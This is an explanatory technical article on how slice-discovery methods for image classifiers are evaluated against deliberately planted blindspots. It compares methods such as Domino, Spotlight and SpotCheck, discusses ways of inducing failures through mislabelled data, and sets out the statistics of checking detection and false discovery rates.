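# Evaluating slice-discovery methods against known blindspots: detection rate, false discovery rate and failures that could not be induced

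## What slice-discovery methods do and why they are tested on planted failures

Slice-discovery methods search a machine-learning model's test data for groups of similar inputs on which the model does badly. A model's average score over a test set, the usual measure of its performance, can be excellent even when the model fails on some recognisable kind of input. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category, although *GH-ESD* (2025) extends the search to models that locate or outline individual objects.

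*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives a much-cited example. It examines a neural network that detects collapsed lungs, among other conditions, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain in the picture. Doctors use this tube to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain on the X-ray means that somebody has already made the diagnosis. The team then scored the network separately on X-rays with and without drains, using the AUC, which is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without.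 Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall AUC mostly reflected treated patients. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a correct answer.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later applied slice discovery to classifiers of the same disease and traced a large part of a known performance gap between men and women to the drain. The gap was significant in the original data, but not when drains were equally common in both sexes. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in newer models that handle both images and text, where good average accuracy hides very poor accuracy on particular diagnoses.

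Oakden-Rayner and colleagues relied on a radiologist and some luck to find their pattern. Going through errors by hand is slow and may yield nothing. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues show all 155 mistakes that a common image classifier made when picking out cars among 50,000 photographs, and invite the reader to find the trend. A trend is hard to see, and some of the apparent mistakes are cars that had been mislabelled.

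### Slices, blindspots and coherence

A slice is a group of inputs that share an attribute, such as photographs of zebras or X-rays without drains. A slice is coherent if its members all fit a single concept that people can understand. No widely used formula captures coherence, because it depends on what a person looking at the group would recognise.

A blindspot is a coherent slice on which the model performs much worse than on the rest of the data. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, put this in symbols. Let f be the model, D the set of labelled images, and p(f, A) the model's performance on a set of images A, measured by accuracy or something similar. A coherent subset Ψ of D is a blindspot when

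p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D \ Ψ),

where D \ Ψ means all the images of D outside Ψ. The sign ≪ leaves open how much worse is "much worse", and each researcher has to settle that. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, asked for a gap of ten percentage points in accuracy.

A slice-discovery method (Plumb and colleagues say "blindspot discovery method") takes a trained model and a set of images labelled only with what the model is supposed to predict. It returns a list of groups of images, usually with the most important first. Each group is a hypothesised blindspot, a kind of image on which the model may fail. Most methods do not name the groups, so a person has to look through the images and describe what they have in common. The model should not have seen these images in training because, as Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) note in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, a deep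 network fits its training data almost perfectly, and its few errors there give little information about how it will perform on other data.

### How four methods form their groups

All four methods that recur in the published tests begin by turning each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its answer. Similar images tend to get similar lists, so one can treat the images as points in a space and look for regions where errors are concentrated. The standard tool is clustering, which groups points that lie close together. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a very simple form of clustering on the embeddings of their X-rays of collapsed lungs. A drain was visible in 17% of the films in the cluster with many errors and 84% of those in the cluster with few, so the algorithm had roughly recovered what the radiologist saw. The same method hardly separated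 anything on a collection of bone X-rays.

Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The Spotlight*, searches the last-hidden-layer embeddings of the model under test. It places a ball in that space and gives an image at position x the weight max(1 − τ‖x − μ‖², 0), which falls from 1 at the centre μ to 0 at the edge. A larger τ makes the ball smaller. Spotlight then moves and resizes the ball to maximise the weighted average loss inside it, where loss measures how wrong the model's answer was. Without a size constraint, the ball would shrink onto the single worst image, so the user sets a minimum total weight; d'Eon and colleagues settled on 2% of the data for vision models. To find another group, Spotlight lowers the losses of the images it has already covered and starts again.

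*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow. It takes its embeddings from a second network, trained to withstand small input changes designed to fool it, because people can recognise the individual features of such "robust" networks more easily. Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the tested model errs, and fits a decision tree to them. The tree sorts images through a short series of yes-or-no questions about feature values, and images that reach the same leaf form a group. For photographs of purses, one question separated out images with a weak value for a feature that seemed to respond to buckles. The tested model's error rate was 42% in that group, compared with 31% on purses overall.

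Domino embeds images with CLIP, a model trained on images and text together so that an image and a fitting description get nearby embeddings. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as overlapping clusters. In Domino, each cluster has a position and spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of the evaluated model's predictions. Fitting all three together favours clusters of similar-looking images on which the evaluated model makes the same type of mistake, such as predicting a car where there is none. A setting called γ controls how much weight labels and predictions get relative to appearance. Because CLIP also embeds text, Domino can propose a phrase that describes each cluster.

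Plumb and colleagues designed PlaneSpot because they suspected that clustering is easier in fewer dimensions. It reduces the tested model's embeddings to two dimensions with scvis, a program biologists use to tell cell types apart. It then adds the model's weighted confidence in the correct class as a third dimension and clusters the points with a Gaussian mixture, a simpler form of the model Domino uses. PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

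| Method | Where the embedding comes from | Reduction | How it forms groups | What it uses about errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | The tested model | None | Moves a ball to where loss is highest | Loss on each image |
| Barlow | A separate robust network | None, but keeps only 20 features | Decision tree | Whether the model erred |
| Domino | CLIP | To 128 dimensions | Mixture model | True label and prediction |
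| PlaneSpot | The tested model | To 2 dimensions | Gaussian mixture | Confidence in the correct class |

Researchers disagree about whether searching a network's embeddings can reveal its failures. Training pushes a network to ignore whatever does not help with its task, so *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) sees a paradox in searching the embeddings for the properties it was trained to ignore. If the network has discarded the property that sets the failing images apart, clustering its embeddings cannot recover it. Eyuboglu and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that a model that relies on a misleading cue, as the lung classifier relied on drains, has to represent that cue somewhere. The objection is therefore probably stronger for failures with other causes, such as when a kind of image is rare in the training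 data.

### Why the error rate of the groups is a poor score

The obvious way to grade a method is to measure how badly the model does on the groups the method returns. To grade Barlow's trees, Singla and colleagues averaged the error rates of the leaves, weighting each leaf by its share of all the errors, and subtracted the model's overall error rate.

A method that returned a random set of misclassified images would get a perfect score on error rate, 100%, but as Plumb and colleagues point out, there may be no description that fits the set. Rewarding size as well does not help. The set of all misclassified images also has a 100% error rate and contains every error, yet a person who looks through it is no further along than the owner of the 155 car mistakes was at the start. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) used random sets of misclassified images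 as the baseline in a study where 15 participants had to say in words where a model fails. Participants were right more often when they saw groups from Domino or PlaneSpot. An error-rate score could not have shown this difference, because the random sets already had the maximum error rate.

Real data show error rate and coherence coming apart in less extreme cases too. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. On blond people it was right 76.4% of the time. Spotlight found a group on which accuracy fell to 26.3%, while the group from the authors' own method reached only 33.8%. By error rate Spotlight wins. Yet the second group scored higher on the authors' measure of coherence, and the sample of it that they printed consisted entirely of men, which is something one can act on. When they just took the blond people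 with the highest losses, they could hardly make out a common pattern. (For people who were not blond the same shortcut did turn up a pattern, women with brown hair or with blond hair that the labels had wrong, so a pile of bad errors is not always a jumble.)

A second problem remains even when a group is coherent. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that gets 90% of photographs of "zebras with people" right. A method that returns only the other 10% produces a coherent group with an error rate of 100%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people. The method picked those images because the model got them wrong, so measuring the error rate on the same images exaggerates the weakness. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) is named after this effect.

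Having people confirm that the groups look coherent is not enough either. Johnson and colleagues asked participants how many of the 20 displayed images matched the description they had written, and found no significant association between that number and whether the model actually did worse on new images of that description. Inspecting the returned groups also can't show which groups a method missed.

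### Planting failures and looking for them

Slice-discovery methods are easier to evaluate when the model's blindspots are already known. The groups a method returns can then be compared with the known blindspots image by image, to count both the blindspots it missed and the groups it returned that aren't real blindspots. Nobody has a full list of blindspots for an ordinary model, so researchers make models that fail in ways chosen beforehand and check whether the method finds those failures.

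Eyuboglu and colleagues give one such example, in which a model was trained to detect neckties in CelebA. They sampled 30,000 images so that neckties and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8, expecting the model to rely on glasses to predict a tie. As they expected, the model was correct for 99.1% of people without a tie, but for only 51.9% of the people without a tie who wore glasses. (The code printed beside the example seems to count wrong answers for the second figure, in which case it should be 48.1%, and the failure is just as clear.) They then ran Domino without giving it the labels for glasses. The top ten images in one of its groups all showed people with glasses and no tie.

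Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases on this principle for the Domino paper. Plumb and colleagues responded in the same year with SpotCheck, whose journal version followed in 2023. SpotCheck replaces photographs with computer-drawn images of simple shapes, such as squares and circles, so that the experimenter knows every feature of every image and can, in principle, know all of the model's blindspots, not only the planted ones. Researchers still normally test slice-discovery methods against known failures. In *CB-SLICE*, for example, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compare their new method with Domino and Spotlight on datasets with known error slices, two of which they planted themselves. Yu and colleagues object that such tests can only cover groups that somebody has labelled, and may miss every other pattern of failure. This objection is fair for tests that use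 photographs, but much weaker for SpotCheck's drawings.

A full test runs as follows.

1. Define the intended blindspots, precisely enough that one can say of any image whether it belongs.
2. Induce them, which means training or altering a model so that it fails on those images.
3. Check that the model really does fail there. Only then is an intended blindspot a true one.
4. Decide what to do with the models in which the intended failure did not appear.
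5. Run the slice-discovery method and compute two rates. The discovery rate is the share of true blindspots that the method covers; "detection rate" is another name for the same quantity. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no true blindspot.
6. Allow for failures that nobody planted, because a group that counts as false may be a real weakness of the model.
7. Compare the methods over many models, and judge how far the results carry over to failures that arise on their own.

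## Defining blindspots that can be scored

The program that draws SpotCheck's images records what it puts in each one, and the experimenter defines the blindspots in terms of that record. Plumb and colleagues took the idea from an earlier test of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a model's output.

### How SpotCheck draws its images

Each picture is 224 by 224 pixels and has a background and usually some objects. The objects can be squares, rectangles, circles or text, and the program places them at random without overlap. Every property the program can vary is an attribute with two possible values, a default and an alternative.

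| Part of the picture | Attribute | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Colour | White | Grey |
| Background | Texture | Solid | Speckled |
| Any object | Presence | Absent | Present |
| Any object | Size | Normal | Small |
| Any object | Colour | Blue | Orange |
| Any object | Texture | Solid | Vertical stripes |
| Square only | Number | One | Two |

Each dataset uses only some of these objects and attributes. It has a background, squares and one to three other kinds of object. Squares are always included because the model's task is to detect whether an image contains one. The program then picks six to eight attributes to vary, always including whether each kind of object is present. For each image, it chooses between two values for each of these attributes with equal probability and leaves the rest at their defaults. For example, circles may come in two colours but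 only one size in one dataset, and the reverse in another.

A blindspot is a list of attribute values, and an image belongs to it if it has every value on the list. One of the paper's examples contains images with a speckled background, a striped orange square and some text, which makes five values because the presence of the square counts as one. Requiring the text to be orange adds a sixth. The number of values is the blindspot's specificity, and SpotCheck's blindspots have five, six or seven. Each free attribute has two equally likely values, so every value added to the list halves the group. Five values match about one image in 32, and seven match about one in 128. More specific blindspots are therefore also rarer in SpotCheck, so if a method misses them, the test can't show whether it failed because the description was longer or because there were fewer images.

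Whenever a blindspot specifies an object's colour, size or texture, SpotCheck makes it also specify that the object is present, because a picture without a circle, for example, has no circle colour.

With attributes like these, one can list every group a description could pick out. A description can require an attribute's default value, require its alternative or leave the attribute unspecified, so eight free attributes give at most 3⁸ − 1 = 6,560 groups. The number is large even for short descriptions. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) counts 162 groups for nine two-valued attributes when a description may mention no more than two.

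But the list is complete only for the chosen attributes. A picture has endless other properties, such as the distance between its square and its circle. Plumb and colleagues include one of them in their definitions, whether the square is above or below the middle of the picture. For the rest, they rely on the trained model being right almost everywhere outside the planted blindspots, which leaves little room for other failures.

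### Why the factors vary independently

Plumb and colleagues wanted to find out what makes a blindspot hard to discover and which method discovers the most. Their main experiment has 100 configurations, each consisting of a dataset, one to three blindspots and a model trained to have them. They sampled the number of free attributes, the number of blindspots and the specificity of each blindspot independently of one another.

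When the number of blindspots and their breadth are drawn independently, configurations with three blindspots contain roughly the same mix of broad and narrow ones as configurations with one. This makes it easier to attribute a difference in average scores to the number of blindspots. If configurations with three blindspots also tended to have narrower ones, a method might score worse on them because of the number or the narrowness, and the averages would not show which.

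Other tests use a fixed number of blindspots. The Domino paper's benchmark, whose public version has 886 settings according to Yu and colleagues, plants a single blindspot in each model. Konforti and colleagues use exactly two known slices in each of their four datasets. Neither design can measure how a method's performance changes with the number of blindspots.

### One set of failures, two correct descriptions

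When a model has several planted blindspots, two different lists of blindspots may describe exactly the same failures, a problem that does not arise with a single blindspot. Plumb and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset that has only two free attributes, X and Y. For example, X = 1 could mean "has a circle" and Y = 1 could mean "has text". Suppose the dataset has 400 images, 100 for each combination.

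The experimenter plants two blindspots. T1 contains all images with X = 1, and T2 contains the images with X = 0 and Y = 1. The model fails on all 300 images that have a circle, text or both. A slice-discovery method returns two groups. H1 contains the images with X = 1 and Y = 0, and H2 contains all images with Y = 1. Together, H1 and H2 cover the same 300 images.

| Images (100 of each) | Planted blindspot | Returned group |
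|---|---|---|
| X = 0, Y = 0 | None | None |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | T2 | H2 |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | T1 | H1 |
| X = 1, Y = 1 | T1 | H2 |

The experimenter's description is "circles, and text without circles", and the method's is "text, and circles without text". Both are correct, and the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The scoring begins with blindspot precision, the share of a returned group that lies inside a given true blindspot. All 100 images of H1 are in T1, so its precision is 1 for T1 and 0 for T2. H2 has 200 images, 100 in T1 and 100 in T2, so its precision is 0.5 for each. In this example, a group belongs to a blindspot only if its precision is 1. H1 therefore belongs to T1, but H2 belongs to neither blindspot, even though the model gets every image in it wrong.

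The next measure is blindspot recall, the share of a true blindspot's images that the groups belonging to it cover. T1 has 200 images and H1 covers 100 of them, so its recall is 0.5. No group belongs to T2, so its recall is 0. Neither reaches the required 1, so the discovery rate is 0 out of 2, even though the method found all 300 failures, included no image that the model gets right and described the failures accurately.

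Accepting imperfect matches does not reliably help. At 0.8, the threshold that Plumb and colleagues use for drawn images, the score is still 0. At 0.5, their threshold for photographs, H2 belongs to both T1 and T2, the recalls become 200/200 and 100/100, and the score rises to 1. A score that depends this much on the threshold is weak evidence about the method, so it is better to leave such pairs out of the test.

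Plumb and colleagues do this by requiring any two blindspots in a configuration to specify opposite values for at least two of the same attributes. T1 and T2 fail this requirement because they specify opposite values only for X. With two attributes, only two pairs of blindspots meet it: "X = 0, Y = 0" with "X = 1, Y = 1", and "X = 0, Y = 1" with "X = 1, Y = 0". No set of three blindspots meets it.

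To see why the rule works, consider a model whose only blindspots are the images with X = 0 and Y = 0 and those with X = 1 and Y = 1. A description that fits images from both blindspots cannot mention X or Y, because specifying either value would exclude one of the blindspots. It therefore also fits images with X = 0 and Y = 1 and images with X = 1 and Y = 0, which the model gets right and which make up half the group. So no single description can fit images from both blindspots and cover only failures, and there is only one way to divide the failures between the two.

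Some tests on photographs meet this condition implicitly. In Waterbirds, one of the datasets that Konforti and colleagues use, the known slices are land birds on water and water birds on land, which conflict on both the bird and the background. Their slices in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, are men with blond hair and women with heavy makeup, which conflict only on sex. Every blond person with heavy makeup is in one slice or the other, so a method could return that group and match neither slice exactly. This probably does little harm, since few men in such photographs wear heavy makeup.

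### What the rule costs

Two attributes allow only two blindspots, so defining three requires at least three attributes on which they can differ. In practice more are needed, because specifying an orange circle takes one value for the circle's presence and another for its color. More blindspots therefore require more free attributes and longer, narrower definitions. Plumb and colleagues chose six to eight free attributes and five to seven values per blindspot because any combination of numbers in these ranges can satisfy the rule and still leave some variety.

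The blindspots in a configuration also become more alike as their number grows, because each new one has to specify attributes that the earlier ones already specify. This happens even when the factors are drawn independently. A method that does worse with three blindspots than with one may do so partly because the three are alike.

Planted blindspots are also less realistic, because failures that nobody planted often overlap. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested a widely used classifier on CelebA, where the right answer was always "person", and it was right 94.4% of the time. The seven weakest groups that their method reported all consisted of people in hats with one further property, such as being female, being young or not smiling. By the dataset's own labels, the error rates in these groups ran from 44% to 69%. Naming any one of these overlapping groups as the true blindspot would be arbitrary.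 Plumb and colleagues found a similar overlap in a model that detects neckties. It did badly on ties without people and on ties with cats, and the second group lies wholly inside the first. SpotCheck never generates blindspots nested in this way.

*GH-ESD* presents a benchmark that addresses the same difficulty in its scoring. Because a failure can be described broadly or finely, a method may split one true group into several or merge several into one. The benchmark's main score therefore depends only on whether a returned group's top-ranked members are correct, not on whether the group covers the whole slice.

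### Blindspots in photographs

To test whether results from drawn shapes also hold for photographs, Plumb and colleagues designed a second set of configurations on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 object categories. They re-split the collection to give the methods a larger test set to search, with 44,584 images. Depending on the configuration, the model's task is to detect whether a photograph contains an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture.

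A broad blindspot is one category from the task, such as "zebras" when the task is to detect animals. A narrow one adds a condition about an object from outside the task, as in "elephants with people" or "dining tables with forks". The condition can also be that the object is absent, as in "bicycles without a backpack". Plumb and colleagues included absences because models sometimes rely on an accompanying object and fail when it is missing, as models that detect collapsed lungs did with chest drains.

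For each task they generated ten configurations with one blindspot, ten with two and ten with three, or 90 across all tasks, and randomly made each blindspot broad or narrow. They accepted a second object only if at least 100 training images showed it with the first and at least 100 showed the first without it. "Elephants with people", for example, needed at least 100 photographs of elephants with people and 100 of elephants without. They set this minimum because they suspected that a model would not learn a very small blindspot. It also excludes objects that nearly always accompany the first one, which would make the narrow blindspot almost identical to the broad one.

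To keep the blindspots apart, they removed every photograph that contained more than one of the task's categories, such as a dog and a cat. A zebra photograph then contains no elephant and an elephant photograph contains no zebra, so the two differ on two labels, as SpotCheck's rule requires.

Specificity is less informative on COCO than in SpotCheck. A COCO blindspot is defined by only one or two objects, while a SpotCheck blindspot is defined by five to seven attribute values. A more specific COCO blindspot also isn't always smaller. Photographs of elephants with people are rarer than photographs of elephants, but a two-object blindspot about a common animal can easily contain more photographs than a one-object blindspot about a rare animal.

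Separate labels do not guarantee separate concepts either. In a smaller experiment on OpenImages, another photograph collection, Plumb and colleagues had models distinguish birds from other animals and used kinds of bird, such as duck, goose and swan, as blindspots. They chose combinations of two and three at random. If a combination contained duck, goose and swan, a method might return all three as one group, and most people would accept "waterfowl" as a description of it. With equal numbers of each bird, the group's precision for each blindspot would be one third, below the threshold of 0.5, so the group would not belong to any of them.

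### Complete descriptions or realistic images

In photographs, experimenters can plant only blindspots defined by features that someone has labelled. COCO has no labels for whether an object is striped, so Plumb and colleagues could not repeat their texture tests on it. Labelling by hand is slow. For the benchmark in *GH-ESD*, three senior researchers defined 42 slices, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person, and annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching about 12,000 images to them.

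Automatic labels take less work to produce but define groups less accurately. Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to label the CelebA photographs. It put 7,393 images in the group of women wearing hats, compared with 2,947 under the dataset's own labels. The classifier's error rate in the group fell from 69% to 38%, presumably because many of the extra images did not belong there. A test that used such labels to define its true blindspots would penalise methods for finding the right images.

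Collevati, Eiter and Higuera, in *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, use computer-rendered scenes of vehicles with recorded type, colour, size, material and texture. They chose the utility bike as one of their target groups because it is easy to mistake for a mountain bike, and they can render as many examples as they need. When they repeated the work on ImageNet, whose photographs carry one label each, they could only select from existing images.

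However, researchers who control how an image is put together may still lack a full description of it. Konforti and colleagues built a dataset by placing two handwritten digits from 0 to 3 side by side and asking a model for the sum. They planted failures on two of the sixteen pairs. Their method also found a failure they had not planted: the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2, apparently because of how some people write the digit. The labels recorded which digits were in the picture but not the handwriting. Such unplanted failures are much less likely with SpotCheck's plain shapes, which is why Plumb and colleagues calculate false discovery rates for those images but only discovery rates for COCO.

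## Making the model fail and checking that it does

After defining the intended blindspots, the experimenter needs a model that fails on them and does well everywhere else. Experimenters usually get one by tampering with the training data, because a neural network learns whatever rule fits that data best. The test images keep their correct labels, so the model's failures show up as wrong answers on those images.

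### Wrong labels

For SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues give every training image in a blindspot the wrong label. In a simplified example, the blindspot is "orange squares with a circle", so every training drawing with an orange square and a circle is labelled "no square". The network should then learn the rule that best fits these data, which is "there is a square, unless it is orange and there is also a circle".

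They put the same wrong labels in the validation set, the images held back from training and used to choose which version of the model to keep. If those labels had been correct, the best-scoring version would tend to be one that had not learned the failure.

Eyuboglu and colleagues use a milder treatment for the "noisy label" slices in the Domino paper. Each label in such a slice is wrong with a fixed probability between 1% and 30%. Similar errors occur in practice when, for example, annotators from one country label street signs from another.

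Mislabelling only part of a slice should be less likely to make the model fail than mislabelling all of it, because training pulls a classifier's estimate of how likely each label is towards the share of similar images that carry that label. If 30% of the squares in a slice are labelled "no square", the best estimate for such an image is a 70% chance of a square, and a model that picks the likelier answer is still right. At 50% the labels in the slice carry no information, and the wrong answer becomes the likelier one only above 50%. Real networks don't match these proportions exactly, so lower rates can still cause errors, especially on images that were already hard to classify.

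Whether mislabelling makes a model fail on a slice also depends on whether the network can recognise the slice. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) labelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, for eleven combinations of a dataset and a characteristic such as age or sex. They also measured how well a network could predict the patient's group from an image. The AUC for this prediction ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where it was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy the easier it was to recognise, while the other group mostly kept its accuracy. A network that can't distinguish the groups has to learn one rule for everybody, and the many correct labels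 then outweigh the few wrong ones.

The size of the group matters too. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a network that sorts mammograms into dense and non-dense breast tissue. The researchers chose one group at a time and, among its patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories, relabelled 30% as non-dense. A group was either all the images from one scanner manufacturer, which a network can identify perfectly, or a random third of the images, which it cannot identify at all. The table gives the network's recall in the affected group, meaning the share of dense images it classified as dense.

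| Group with wrong labels | Share of all images | Recall without wrong labels | Recall, correct validation labels | Recall, wrong validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm scanners | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE scanners | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic scanners | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| Random third | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

Stanley and colleagues used the validation labels to set the network's cut-off between dense and non-dense. They set a single cut-off for all images, which probably explains how 30% wrong labels harmed the small groups so much. The wrong labels lowered the network's scores for Fujifilm images, but the cut-off depended mostly on Hologic images and hardly moved. In the random third, recall fell only when the validation labels were wrong, and it fell by about as much in the other two thirds, so the model was worse overall but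 had no blindspot. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) extends this work to models that outline structures in images, where the effect of wrong labels also depends on how well the network can separate the groups.

### Rare groups and misleading correlations

Eyuboglu and colleagues also induce failures by choosing which images to include, leaving the labels unchanged. For a "rare" slice, they keep only enough images of one subclass to make up 1% to 10% of its class. Errors on so few images add little to the total loss that training minimises, so the network may never learn to classify them. In one case from dcbench, the public collection of the Domino paper's test cases, the class is "food" and the rare subclass is "hay", at 1.7%. A real-world example is speech recognition, where systems do worse for African American speakers because their training recordings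 include too few of these speakers.

For a "correlation" slice, the correct label is made to correlate with another attribute, as neckties were with eyeglasses in the CelebA example. The correlation strength ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.

To reach a target correlation r, they calculate how many images of each kind to keep. Let n be the total number of images, n_y the number with the label (a tie) and n_c the number with the attribute (glasses). The number that should have both is

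n_both = r(n − 1)s_y s_c + n_y n_c / n.

The last term is the number of images expected to have both if ties and glasses were independent, and the first term is the surplus that creates the correlation. The standard deviations s_y and s_c are √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the share of images with a tie or the share with glasses. For 1,000 images, half with ties and half with glasses, both standard deviations are 0.5. A correlation of 0.6 then requires 0.6 × 999 × 0.25 + 250, or about 400 images with both, and subtraction gives the other three counts.

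| | Glasses | No glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | 400 | 100 |
| No tie | 100 | 400 |

(The formula for the standard deviation in the paper lacks the square root. Anyone who follows it as printed will keep only about 287 images with both and get a correlation of 0.15.)

The slice consists of the 200 people with a tie or glasses but not both. A network that relied only on glasses would get all of them wrong but still be right on 80% of the images. The same shortcut is right 90% of the time with a correlation of 0.8, but only 60% with 0.2, where relying on it does little to improve accuracy. We should therefore expect many failed attempts at the low end of the correlation range.

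Experimenters can also add the misleading cue themselves. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) trained a network to sort X-rays into five age groups. In three separate runs, they put a tag, a stripe or a blur on every mid-puberty training image and left the test images unchanged. A network that has learned "a stripe means mid-puberty" will fail on mid-puberty test images, which have no stripe. In each run, the worst group their slice-discovery method returned consisted of mid-puberty images.

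### How often each method works

Plumb and colleagues compared several ways of inducing blindspots on 50 SpotCheck configurations that they had set aside for the purpose.

| Treatment of the blindspot images in training | Configurations in which the model learned the intended blindspots |
|---|---|
| All labels wrong | 50 of 50 |
| Each label wrong with probability 50% | 36 of 50 |
| Each label wrong with probability 30% | 5 of 50 |
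| Images left out | 0 of 50 |

In the last row, leaving every image from the blindspot out of training did the model no harm. Orange squares, circles and speckled backgrounds all appear elsewhere in the training data, and only the combination is new. A square looks the same whatever appears with it, so what the model had learned about squares carried over to the missing images. If leaving a group out does no harm, making it rare will hardly do any either, so rarity is probably useless for inducing blindspots in SpotCheck's drawings. It is more likely to work with photographs, where a rare subclass can look unlike the rest of its class, as hay looks unlike bread and fruit.

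The 30% row is not directly comparable with the Domino paper, though it looks bad for that paper's noisy-label slices, which have at most 30% wrong labels. Plumb and colleagues do not state how much worse the model had to be for a configuration to count as a success. The images also differ, and Plumb and colleagues started from a network already trained on other images, while Eyuboglu and colleagues started from random weights.

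The Domino paper does not report a success rate for inducing failures, but its counts of test cases may allow an estimate. For natural images, there are 520 correlation cases, 177 rare cases and 287 noisy-label cases with trained models, compared with 520, 197 and 394 with simulated predictions, where induction cannot fail. If the missing cases are trained models that did not fail as intended, noisy labels induced the intended failure in 73% of cases, though the difference may have other causes.

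Even labels that are all wrong do not always induce a blindspot on photographs. In the main COCO experiment, the model learned all its intended blindspots in 65 of 90 configurations: 26 of 30 with one blindspot, 20 of 30 with two and 19 of 30 with three. Much of this decline is expected, because a configuration with more blindspots has more chances to fail. If the model learned each blindspot independently 87% of the time, the rate for single blindspots, about 23 configurations would succeed with two blindspots and 20 with three. Narrow blindspots were harder to induce. Of 60 further models with a single two-object blindspot, such as "elephants with people", 12 failed to learn it, even though Plumb and colleagues had restricted the main object to categories that had worked on their own.

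On OpenImages, where each blindspot was one kind of bird, the same treatment worked in 48 of 49 configurations. Each kind of bird had at least 1,000 images, and swans are probably easier for a network to recognise as a group than "elephants with people".

### Checking the trained model

A model can reproduce every wrong label in its training data and still have no blindspot, because it may have memorised the individual mislabelled elephant images yet recognise new elephants correctly. The induction check, like slice discovery itself, therefore has to use images that the model was not trained on.

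| Test | What the researchers compare | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| SpotCheck's drawings | Accuracy on validation images | Near zero inside the blindspots, 99% outside |
| COCO and OpenImages (Plumb and colleagues) | Recall on a separate test set | At least 20 percentage points lower inside |
| Domino paper | Accuracy | At least 10 percentage points lower inside |

SpotCheck has by far the strictest check, but a model with 99% accuracy outside the planted blindspots could still have others. A group defined by seven attribute values contains one image in 128, so a model could fail on all of it and lose only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

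The choice between recall and accuracy matters when all the images in a slice belong to one class. Suppose that half of the photographs show an animal, and that a model recognises 75% of each kind of animal and 99% of the photographs without animals. Its accuracy is 87% overall but 75% on zebras. A check for a 10-point drop in accuracy would count zebras as a blindspot, although the model does no worse on them than on any other animal. Recall would show no gap, because it compares zebras only with other animals.

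The choice of comparison group makes a smaller difference. Yu and colleagues define a failing slice by comparing it with the whole population, including the slice itself, which makes the gap slightly smaller than a comparison with the rest of the data would. If a slice holds a tenth of the data, a ten-point gap to the rest is a nine-point gap to the whole.

### How a check can be wrong

When a slice has few test images, chance alone can produce a large gap in recall. Suppose the model's true recall is 90% outside the slice and 80% inside. The true gap is 10 points, so the model should not pass a check that requires a gap of at least 20 points. But if the test set has only 40 images from the slice, the model passes whenever it gets 28 or fewer of them right, which happens 8.8% of the time (this text's calculation, using the exact binomial distribution and assuming that measured recall outside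 the slice is exactly 90%). With 400 images, the model would almost never pass.

The check can also wrongly fail a model. A model with a true recall of 65% inside the slice has a gap of 25 points, so it should pass. But when tested on 40 images, it gets 29 or more right about 21% of the time, and so fails the check.

Reporting the gap in recall with an interval is better than reporting only that a model passed. If the model answers 28 of 40 examples inside the blindspot correctly, a 95% interval for its true recall there runs from about 55% to 82%. If recall outside the blindspot is 90%, the gap could be anywhere from 8 to 35 points. To be confident that the gap exceeds 20 points, an experimenter should require the whole interval for the gap to lie above 20, which here means at most 22 correct answers.

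*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports average accuracy of 76.3 ± 0.7% and worst-group accuracy of 57.3 ± 1.3% in a test with hidden slices, with 95% intervals over five random seeds. These intervals mainly show how much the result varies from run to run. If every run uses the same few test images from the slice, the intervals can be narrow even when accuracy on the slice is poorly measured. A small slice therefore needs an interval that also accounts for the number of images.

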